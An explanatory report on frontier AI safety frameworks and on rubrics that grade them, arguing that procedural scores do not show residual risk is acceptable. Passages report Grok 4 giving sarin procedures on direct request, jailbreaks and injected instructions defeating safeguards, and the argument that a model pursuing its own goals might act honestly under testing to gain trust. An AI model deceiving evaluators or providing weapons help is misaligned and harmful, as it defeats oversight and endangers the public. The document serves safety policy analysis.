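# Whether Good Procedure Shows That an AI Safety Framework Is Adequate to the Risk

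## What is a safety framework, and what would make one adequate?

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The dangers they commonly cover are help with chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and loss of control over a model. Outside groups have begun to grade the frameworks using rubrics that give credit for clear thresholds, named responsibilities, audits and disclosure, but people disagree over whether a high grade is any indication of how much danger remains.

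### Where the frameworks came from

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and the start-up Magic in July 2024. Only these four companies had published frameworks when Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) surveyed the field in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*.

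At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish its own framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assesses twelve, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, give "at least 12", more than double the number at the start of 2025.

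That left eight signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six of them had published no framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI only. In 2026 much of the activity came from companies already among the twelve. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California has required frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, under the law described in Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

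Companies revise their frameworks, sometimes substantially, so anyone judging a framework needs to specify the version. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years. Version 2.2, in May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of one security standard. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that added public safety roadmaps and periodic reports on the risk from all the company's deployed models. The two most recent revisions changed the thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. Version 3.4, of July 2026, was still at the top of METR's *Published company policies* in November. OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

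### The four usual parts

Alaga and colleagues divide a typical framework into risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, follows much the same order.

Under risk identification, the company works out how one of its models could contribute to a catastrophe. It writes down threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to large-scale harm. From these it derives capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it must have stronger safeguards in place. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Companies set their thresholds for the same danger at slightly different levels. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known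 threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic's nearest equivalent was significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, both in making or obtaining a weapon and in deploying it. Some frameworks differ more than this. Cohere's concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, most of which are harms on a different scale from a pandemic.

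Risk assessment is the gathering of evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold. The main tool is the evaluation, one or more tests for a particular dangerous ability. Evaluators have to try to draw out everything a model can do, because careless testing makes it look weaker than it is, and seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to do this. But a company may also decide that it has reached a threshold on grounds other than a test result, and that decision can involve a lot of judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged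 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Risk mitigation covers safeguards, the measures that lower risk. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without any of the developer's controls. Others govern how people can use the model. In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers that it planned for models with more dangerous abilities: vetting of users who need looser restrictions, automatic filters on requests and answers in real time, slower and deeper monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when somebody finds a way around the other layers. Developers use several layers because each one can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers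 who plant hostile instructions in a model's input still succeed about half the time when they get ten tries, although developers' figures have been improving. The risk that remains with all the safeguards in place is called residual risk. Most frameworks also provide for halting as a last resort if the safeguards fall short. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the frameworks and for halting development in eight.

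The fourth part, risk governance, covers who decides, who checks and how the document may change. All twelve frameworks have something on accountability and updating. For example, in version 3.2 of its framework, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### One rule, from threat to safeguard

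The core of most frameworks is a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections will be in place. OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a good example because the company applied it several times in 2026.

The threat is that someone uses a model to break into important computer systems, or that a model does so by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats cybersecurity as one of three "tracked categories". An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, has to approve the threat model for each category.

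OpenAI derives two capability thresholds from the threat model. "High" means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. "Critical" means it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

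The next step is to test whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI ran preliminary evaluations on Astra, an unreleased model, and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had rated earlier models High. After further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

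The safeguards depend on which threshold a model has reached. At High, according to the text METR reproduces, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model, with suitable security during development. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. That explains why OpenAI acted in August on only a possibility. It paused some work on Astra and kept a significant number of research workloads on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web reports that OpenAI also required a new form of monitoring, which takes roughly 20% extra computing, for its most capable training runs. In November, the company gave the same Critical rating to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber,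 and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

This rule is fairly concrete except for the word "sufficiently". To apply it, someone has to decide how much residual risk is tolerable, and OpenAI set no number for that in the rule.

Anthropic has since changed how it presents its own pairing of thresholds and protections. In version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a table matching capability thresholds with mitigations is among the company's recommendations for the whole industry. It describes what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low if everyone followed it.

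### Catastrophic and acceptable

Little is settled about how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Alaga and colleagues set the cut-off at 10,000 or more human deaths, or $100 billion or more in economic costs to society, and they concede that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes much lower figures in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could seek to block a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These figures are triggers for court action, so they serve a different purpose from Alaga and colleagues' cut-off.

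The other quantity is how probable such an outcome may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. Alaga and colleagues point out that there is no universal standard for this, and each developer decides for itself. A developer's risk tolerance is the most risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity, such as "no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills 10,000 people". Many of the phrases companies use are less precise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy aimed to reduce risk "to acceptable levels", and OpenAI uses "sufficiently" in the same way.

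The choice of tolerance can decide the verdict by itself. Suppose two developers have identical models and identical safeguards, and that the residual risk of a 10,000-death event is one in 100,000 per year for each. The first tolerates one in 1,000 and the second one in a million. By its own standard the first is well inside the limit, while the second exceeds its limit tenfold. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has an agreed way of measuring the real ones.)

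A safety framework is adequate if following it would keep risk at or below an acceptable level. A company with an adequate framework can still be dangerous if it ignores the framework. A claim of adequacy is also incomplete unless it specifies who decides what level of risk is acceptable, whether that is the developer, a government, or the people who would bear the harm.

### Three questions about one document

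A hypothetical office building has 400 people in it and a written fire plan. The plan names a warden and a deputy for every floor. It includes a schedule for drills and alarm tests, an assembly point across the road, an extinguisher log and a date for the next annual review. An inspector with a checklist would find every item present. But the only way out is a staircase whose door lets through 60 people a minute. In a serious fire, smoke would fill the stairs after four minutes, with 160 people still inside.

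A safety framework invites the same three questions as the fire plan:

1. Does the document describe a sound process?
2. Does the company follow it?
3. Would following it keep the risk acceptable?

A reader can largely answer the first question from the text alone. "The plan names a warden for every floor" is a procedural criterion, which a document meets by describing a process. In a safety framework, the equivalents are setting capability thresholds, naming a responsible officer and commissioning an audit. The second question is about adherence, and answering it takes drill records or a visit to the building. The third is about adequacy. To answer it for the office, somebody has to measure the door, count the occupants and know how fast smoke spreads. The door may be too narrow even if everyone attends every drill. Conversely, a small shop with two wide exits and no written plan may be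 perfectly safe.

Anthropic's policy provides a real example. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. This was a failure of adherence, though Anthropic judged that it had minimal consequences for safety. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months, which would have made the same timing compliant. Neither the late evaluations nor the policy change shows whether testing every three or six months is often enough to catch a dangerous ability before it matters, which is part of the third question.

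Alaga and colleagues similarly distinguish a framework's effectiveness, meaning whether it would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, from whether the company actually follows it. They state that effectiveness need not match what the industry currently regards as good practice. They write that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until somebody can formally verify that they are safe.

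## What do the existing rubrics measure?

Most criteria in the published rubrics are procedural. A few are adequacy tests, which a framework passes only if the remaining risk would be acceptable. The rubrics differ in how much weight these tests carry and in what a grader can examine to apply them.

### Asking whether a framework would work

Alaga and colleagues built their rubric around the distinction between effectiveness and adherence. They published it in September 2024 through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Of its seven criteria, credibility and robustness concern effectiveness, while feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern adherence. The other two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern assurance, which is whether outsiders can check either. Each criterion has two to four indicators, 21 in all, to help graders choose a letter from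 A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

Credibility tests adequacy, because the grader judges how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. Suppose a framework relies on automatic filters to stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon. Under the indicator "causal pathways", the grader looks for an argument with no missing steps from the threat, through the capability threshold and the tests, to the claim that the filters keep the remaining risk acceptably low. Under "empirical evidence", the grader looks for results that support each step, such as an experiment comparing novices who use the filtered model with novices who have only a search engine. Under "expert opinion", the grader checks whether specialists accept the argument.

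These indicators are demanding. Alaga and colleagues want evidence that has been peer-reviewed and replicated, but they acknowledge that it will often be missing because frameworks are new, academic publishing is slow, and findings from other industries may not apply to AI. They treat agreement among experts as weaker evidence because experts can share a bias.

Of the other 18 indicators, only one clearly calls for a judgement about adequacy. For that indicator, which falls under robustness, the grader decides whether the framework's safety margins are adequate, for example because the company brings in safeguards before a model reaches the threshold that requires them. The other three robustness indicators are procedural and cover whether the company uses several complementary methods, stress-tests the framework and keeps revising it. Nine indicators deal with adherence, such as whether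 somebody is clearly responsible for the framework and whether the staff who carry it out are protected from interference by others, such as the product team. The last five deal with assurance. Under one of these, a company gets credit for having independent experts review the framework's effectiveness, whatever they conclude.

About four of the 21 indicators bear directly on adequacy, but some of the procedural ones also help graders judge it. Under transparency, for instance, graders check whether the company gives reasons for its choices, and Alaga and colleagues point out that these reasons are particularly important for judging credibility. If a company never explains why it thinks a filter is good enough, graders have no causal pathway to examine.

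Even the credibility grade is hard to interpret, because each letter combines how fully a framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement is left, and whether the company's effort is commensurate with the stakes. A C, for example, means that the effort falls just short of commensurate. But effort doesn't show that the risk is low, since a company could work extremely hard on safeguards for a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe. There might also be little room for improvement only because nobody has thought of anything better.

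Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, each grade the framework. In a Delphi study, the experts also read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can then change their grades. In an audit, a smaller group gets confidential information, interviews key staff and may watch or run safety tests. Alaga and colleagues recommend audits especially for credibility and the three adherence criteria, so they expect a grader to answer their adequacy test better from inside the company than from the published text. But an audit depends on the company's cooperation and takes more time than a survey.

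The paper lists six limitations:

- The grades indicate what a company should improve but not how.
- Many criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders may disagree.
- Few people have the expertise to grade credibility and robustness.
- The list of criteria is probably incomplete.
- The six letters may be hard to tell apart, especially in the middle.
- The criteria carry no weights, although they are unlikely to be equally important.

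Alaga and colleagues write that a framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on everything else "would not be praiseworthy". Partly for this reason, they advise against a single overall grade, though a footnote sketches a formula for one. They also think some subjectivity is appropriate, because it may be hard to specify what a good framework contains.

Alaga and colleagues gave sample grades to five made-up frameworks and did not grade any real company. The only earlier set of criteria they found came from a 2024 article by Titus for the Federation of American Scientists, which listed nine qualities that a framework should have, including clarity and robustness. Alaga and colleagues added levels of quality for each criterion.

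### Scoring what a document contains

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, wrote a much more detailed rubric. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

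For each criterion, a scorer compares the framework's text with a checklist and chooses one of seven scores: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, 50% that it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% that it is exemplary. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and a second did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published a quotation and a reason to support each score, so readers can see where they disagree.

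SaferAI's scores are low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies got 20% or less. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the total a company would reach if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion. SaferAI presents its benchmark as aspirational, since companies have had only a few years to develop AI risk management, while the nuclear industry has had decades. But the peer ceiling suggests that companies could do much better than the median with provisions that already exist in the industry.

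These scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

SaferAI discloses that it helped to write one of the frameworks it graded, that of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. A framework written with SaferAI's help might contain the things SaferAI looks for, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. But its score was still low, at 24%, and others can use the published reasons to check whether the grading was generous. In a further overlap, three of the paper's six authors also worked on the 2025 proposal from which the criteria derive.

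The paper states that its scores show whether a company has made commitments, not how good those commitments are. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous ability before release. It could also score well for having auditors who lack expertise or independence. The paper says its method "cannot detect these quality gaps", and that finding them would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards perform as intended.

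For example, Anthropic received 75% on external audits for committing to have a third party review its compliance with its own framework about once a year. Anthropic's policy limited this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 received 90% for firmly committing to annual compliance audits and promising to seek outside advice on its assessments. Neither company had to commit to an outside check on whether its safeguards were sufficient.

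The paper also scores how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Again, the paper's reasons for these scores concern the form of the schedule, not whether a dangerous ability could emerge between rounds of tests.

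SaferAI's scorers made a document-level assessment, judging only the text of the frameworks, without access to models, tests or staff. A casual reader could easily miss this because the scoring scale uses words that describe quality, such as "complete, robust, and mature" for implementation at 90%. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also used system cards (the reports that developers publish about particular models) and research papers. It later limited the evidence to the frameworks because those other documents vary a lot in depth, and because a company that once did something has not necessarily committed to doing it again.

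### What proof is worth in SaferAI's total

SaferAI's rubric does contain adequacy tests, and since the paper publishes its weights, anyone can work out how much they count. Four criteria call for the developer to show that its measures are sufficient:

| What the framework has to show | Share of total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Each pairing of a threshold with a level of protection keeps risk below the company's tolerance | 3.25% | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
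| Security measures reach the level the company requires | 1.75% | 50% (Amazon) |
| Protections against misuse reach the level the company requires | 1.75% | 25% (six companies) |
| Protections against loss of control reach the level the company requires | 1.5% | 50% (OpenAI) |

The four criteria add up to 8.25% of the total. A framework that offered no proof would therefore lose at most 8.25 points out of 100. It might lose fewer, because strong outside verification can earn the marks for security and misuse protections instead. The leading companies get few of their points from these criteria, about 1.4 of Anthropic's 34 and about 2.4 of OpenAI's 33.

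Even these criteria test adequacy only against standards the company chose. Three compare a protection with the company's own required level, and the fourth refers to the company's own risk tolerance, which most of the twelve companies barely define. Companies can also earn part of the marks for having a process. Anthropic and Meta got 25% on misuse protections because they had committed to stress-testing them, although SaferAI found that no company had supplied proof. Amazon did somewhat better on security because it verifies some of its measures with formal methods, which check software mathematically.

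A few other criteria concern sufficiency less directly. One is whether the company tries as hard as a real attacker would to draw out a model's abilities, and OpenAI scored 90% on it. Most of the remaining weight goes to whether the framework describes something.

By contrast, a company can raise its overall score a lot by improving its governance. The peer ceiling for governance is 75%, against 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. According to SaferAI, this is because companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If a company with the median overall score of 18% and the median governance score of 20% copied its peers' best governance provisions, it would gain almost 14 points, even if it changed nothing else, including its thresholds, tests and safeguards. Its overall score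 would then be about 32%, just behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Better governance might well make the company safer over time, for example if a risk committee refused to approve a hasty release. SaferAI says that raising scores in general from the median to the peer ceiling could substantially improve safety, assuming that the quality of a framework correlates with lower risk. The scores are not evidence for that assumption. SaferAI also raises the possibility that some companies find it easy to make ambitious promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers to be at the frontier, and such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises.

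The paper draws a stronger conclusion from low scores. It argues that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, "likely describes inadequate risk management". This conclusion is reasonable for a company that is building highly dangerous models and offers only a vague plan. It is less convincing for a company whose models can do little harm, which may not need an elaborate framework, just as the small shop with two wide exits doesn't need a fire plan. And a company with strong internal practices may write little about them, as SaferAI acknowledges.

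SaferAI expects a framework that scores high on its 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics, such as the one by Alaga and colleagues. That seems likely for transparency and compliance, where the two rubrics assess similar things, but it would be surprising for credibility, because so few of SaferAI's points depend on proof.

Still, scoring the presence of commitments has advantages, most clearly that it makes changes visible. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers certain unredacted publications. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated AI research partly by an example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but later replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". SaferAI lowered both companies' scores. A scorer can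 notice that a promise has become weaker or harder to check without judging how dangerous the models are, and two scorers working from the same text should largely agree.

### Leaving the weights to experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives SaferAI's categories to a panel of experts and lets them decide what matters. The Summer 2026 edition of its index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain covers safety frameworks, and its four indicators are SaferAI's four dimensions. SaferAI also shared the evidence it had collected but had no part in the grading.

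Seven academics and policy specialists graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They received sheets of evidence on every company and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The sheets described absolute standards, so reviewers were not simply ranking the companies against one another. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. It converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F) and averaged them across reviewers to get the domain score. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores.

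The panel had much more to read than SaferAI's scorers had. Its evidence ran up to 3 June 2026 and included system cards, research papers, test results, news reports and a company survey that five of the nine companies answered. Some domains explicitly cover conduct. Under "risk assessment", for example, reviewers look at tests that companies have carried out and disregard those they have only promised. The wider evidence can also affect grades in the frameworks domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, but each received a D- there, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams.

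Reviewers on this panel can treat adequacy as the main question, and can even let residual risk alone decide the grade. Some of the published comments are plainly about adequacy. In the existential safety domain, one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". SaferAI's scorers used checklists and fixed weights, so they had much less opportunity to express such a judgement.

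The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell what went into a grade. Suppose one reviewer gives a framework an A for its detailed governance and another gives it an F because nothing in it shows that the safeguards work. The average is a C, the same as if both reviewers had given it a C. The institute publishes selected comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell the two cases apart. It acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators and keeping the grades consistent.

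The panel also lacks some of the facts it would need to judge adequacy. The institute cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, an important safeguard, because they rarely disclose this. An expert's opinion about the residual risk will therefore be partly a guess.

AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, judged companies on more than their frameworks. It rated how well they were working to prevent catastrophic risks, using evidence that included safety research and reports on individual models. It was last updated in September 2025, but the institute still uses its record of companies' technical safety research.

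Different kinds of evidence can produce very different results. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The institute's panel also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes the difference to what each assessment counts. Meta's framework had firmer commitments to model risks and monitor models after release, but the other assessments also counted what the companies had published and done. The paper describes the results as complementary.

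A grader who reads only the final version of a framework can miss evidence in earlier drafts and test results. xAI's draft framework, for example, had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on cybersecurity tests, according to SaferAI, which cites AI Lab Watch. The final framework, published in August, had no specific thresholds. Someone grading it would notice that, but not that a released model had already exceeded the draft's thresholds.

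The table below compares the rubrics. The last column shows whether graders have to judge a framework's adequacy to the risk and what they could use to do so.

| Rubric | Unit graded | Evidence read | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titus's nine criteria (2024) | None; a list of qualities for frameworks in general | None; no grading | No verdict on any particular framework |
| Alaga and colleagues | One framework, with a letter for each of seven criteria | The framework and experts' knowledge; in an audit, also confidential documents, interviews and tests | Yes, under credibility. Graders need a causal argument with evidence behind it, and inside access helps |
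| AI Lab Watch | One company | Frameworks, safety research, reports on models and other public information | Indirectly, through a judgement of the company's efforts to avert catastrophe |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | One framework, with a percentage for each of 65 criteria | The framework's text only | In four criteria worth 8.25% of the total. Graders can check whether the text offers proof, but not whether safeguards work |
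| Future of Life Institute | One company, with a letter for each of six domains | Public documents, test results, news reports and a company survey | At each reviewer's discretion. Reviewers rely on expert judgement and on company claims that they cannot verify |

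## How can a framework score well and still leave too much risk?

A company can meet almost any procedural criterion well or badly. Critics of procedural grading argue that how well the company meets it largely determines how much risk remains, and that graders will miss this if they check only whether a threshold, an auditor or a testing schedule exists. SaferAI concedes that its own scores have this limitation.

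A company that sets a capability threshold accepts the risk from every model below it. For example, a framework might require strong filters once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen. This threshold is clear, and outsiders could test for it. But a model that gets the novice through nine steps out of ten might already be very dangerous, and the company could release it without the filters.

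A threshold is also hard to judge in isolation. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, reviewed the first version of Google DeepMind's framework and thought six of its seven thresholds felt high. But he added that nobody could call them too high without knowing which safeguards went with them, and the framework didn't connect the two. If a company already protects all its models well, a high threshold may do little harm. Google DeepMind (2025), in an announcement it later updated, says it added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas in April 2026 to spot less extreme risks sooner.

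Some companies measure risk relative to their competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could weaken standards across the industry, since one company's careless release would make the next company's release look acceptable.

Auditors raise the same problem, because a company can hire one who lacks the skill or independence to find anything wrong. Readers may not even learn who did the work. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) cited "independent third-party assessments" as evidence that its models were worse at cyberattacks than a human professional. The first version of xAI's report on Grok 4 had named the tester as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI removed the name a day or two later but kept the claim. Stein-Perlman didn't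 know why. The tester was well qualified, but anyone who read only the later version couldn't tell.

### Two firms with the same grade

A procedural grade leaves out details that can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Two firms offer equally capable models. Every year, people make 100 serious attempts to use each firm's model for a mass-casualty attack. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success with unrestricted help from the model and fails without it. Both firms' frameworks describe layered filters, quarterly stress tests, a responsible officer and an annual compliance audit in almost identical wording, so they earn the same grade. But Firm A's safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, while Firm B's stop 80%.

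| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that each of these succeeds | 2% | 2% |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 0.02 | 0.4 |

At these rates, Firm A's model would contribute to a successful attack about once every 50 years, and Firm B's about once every two and a half years. The risk is 20 times as high at Firm B because it stops 80% of attempts and lets 20% through, while Firm A stops 99% and lets 1% through. Outside testers can estimate these percentages at least roughly, but frameworks don't usually include them.

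Suppose a third firm has safeguards as good as Firm A's, but has set its capability threshold so high that its model hasn't reached the threshold. The safeguards therefore stay off, and the expected number of successful attacks is two per year, five times Firm B's figure. A grader who gives credit for a clear threshold and well-specified safeguards would have no reason to mark this firm down.

Firm A's safeguards are much better than Firm B's, but they could still be inadequate. Firm A's risk of a successful attack is about one in 50 per year, roughly 20,000 times the one-in-a-million tolerance used as an example earlier. If each successful attack killed 10,000 people, Firm A's model would cause about 200 expected deaths per year.

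The residual risk also depends on facts about the model and the world. A fourth firm might have safeguards as leaky as Firm B's, but a model so weak that even unrestricted help gives an attacker only a 0.02% chance of success. Its expected number of attacks would be 0.004 per year, a fifth of Firm A's.

### xAI's one in twenty

Few companies have published a number that outsiders could use for even a rough calculation of this kind. METR (2025) observed in March that xAI and Magic emphasised quantitative benchmarks heavily, unlike most other developers. In its August framework, xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries before deployment. It measured this on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

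xAI is not an example of a company with high grades. SaferAI gave its framework 16%, slightly below the median, and the Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade in 2026. But this particular commitment has much of what a procedural grader looks for. It is clear and numerical, and xAI made it a condition of deployment.

Stein-Perlman thought the plan was "on the right track but not effective". He pointed out that xAI hadn't specified whether the limit applied when users tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. Even if it did, a low answer rate on a fixed set of questions might not carry over to real users, who can keep changing their approach. He wanted xAI to have people attack the safeguards, and to plan how to notice and block new jailbreaks quickly.

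Persistence matters because a user's chance of getting at least one answer grows with each try. Suppose a model answers 5% of restricted queries, the most that xAI's limit could allow. A user who asks once has a 5% chance of getting an answer, but one who asks 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95^50). The chance is better than even after 14 tries.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that each has a 5% chance of working regardless of the others. The real chance of getting an answer could be lower or higher. If a model always answers the same 5% of questions and refuses the rest, asking a refused question 50 times won't get an answer. A company might also close the account of someone who keeps asking. But people can learn from each refusal and rephrase. The average answer rate also doesn't matter for a user who finds a universal jailbreak,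 one that works on almost any request, because, as AI Lab Watch notes, that user can use it every time.

A single answer may not help an attacker much. Suppose an attack requires answers to ten different questions, and a model answers each one 1 time in 20. With one independent try at each question, the chance of getting all ten answers is about one in ten trillion. With 50 tries at each, it is about 45%. The same answer rate could therefore go with a tiny risk or a large one. To find out which, a grader would have to know how many tries users get, how much each answer helps them, and whether the test questions resemble what attackers ask.

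xAI reported that Grok 4 did much better than its limit required, answering 0% or 1% of harmful queries even when users tried jailbreaks. At 1%, 50 independent tries would still produce at least one answer about 39% of the time. Stein-Perlman also doubted that these figures reflected real use. The rate was 14% on another test, AgentHarm. And after xAI had published its results, the model still complied with his direct request for procedures to make sarin, a nerve agent. It refused a week later. He suggested that xAI's test set might be unrealistic, for instance if it included only queries that openly state an intention to do harm.

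Stein-Perlman objected more strongly to xAI's limit for loss of control, which required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Stein-Perlman argued that the benchmark has little to do with whether a model pursues its own goals, and that such a model might behave honestly during tests to gain trust. He added that 50% would be far too high even if the benchmark measured the right thing. Evasions and refusals don't count as dishonest, so a model could lie in 49% of cases, evade the question in 51%, and pass without giving one honest answer.

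xAI repeated both limits word for word in December 2025, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). They are gone from the version in force since 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). (The company now calls itself SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026).) Instead, xAI says that it applies acceptance criteria with a safety margin to each risk and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. It doesn't state the criteria or the size of the margin.

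The new version addresses some of Stein-Perlman's concerns. xAI now says it tests its models' resistance to cyber misuse against both public and non-public jailbreaks, monitors them after release, and considers attacks by human experts when judging whether a model has reached a threshold. It also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, including estimates of the probability and severity of harm. On a checklist, these additions might well earn more points than the missing numbers lose. The new process may also be safer, but an outsider can no longer work out what answer rate xAI would tolerate, let alone what that rate means for risk.

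### Adding up the grades

Even when graders judge a framework's effectiveness directly, an overall grade can hide their verdict. Suppose they score two frameworks from 0 to 1 on each of the three categories that Alaga and colleagues use:

| | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective but well run | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Middling throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

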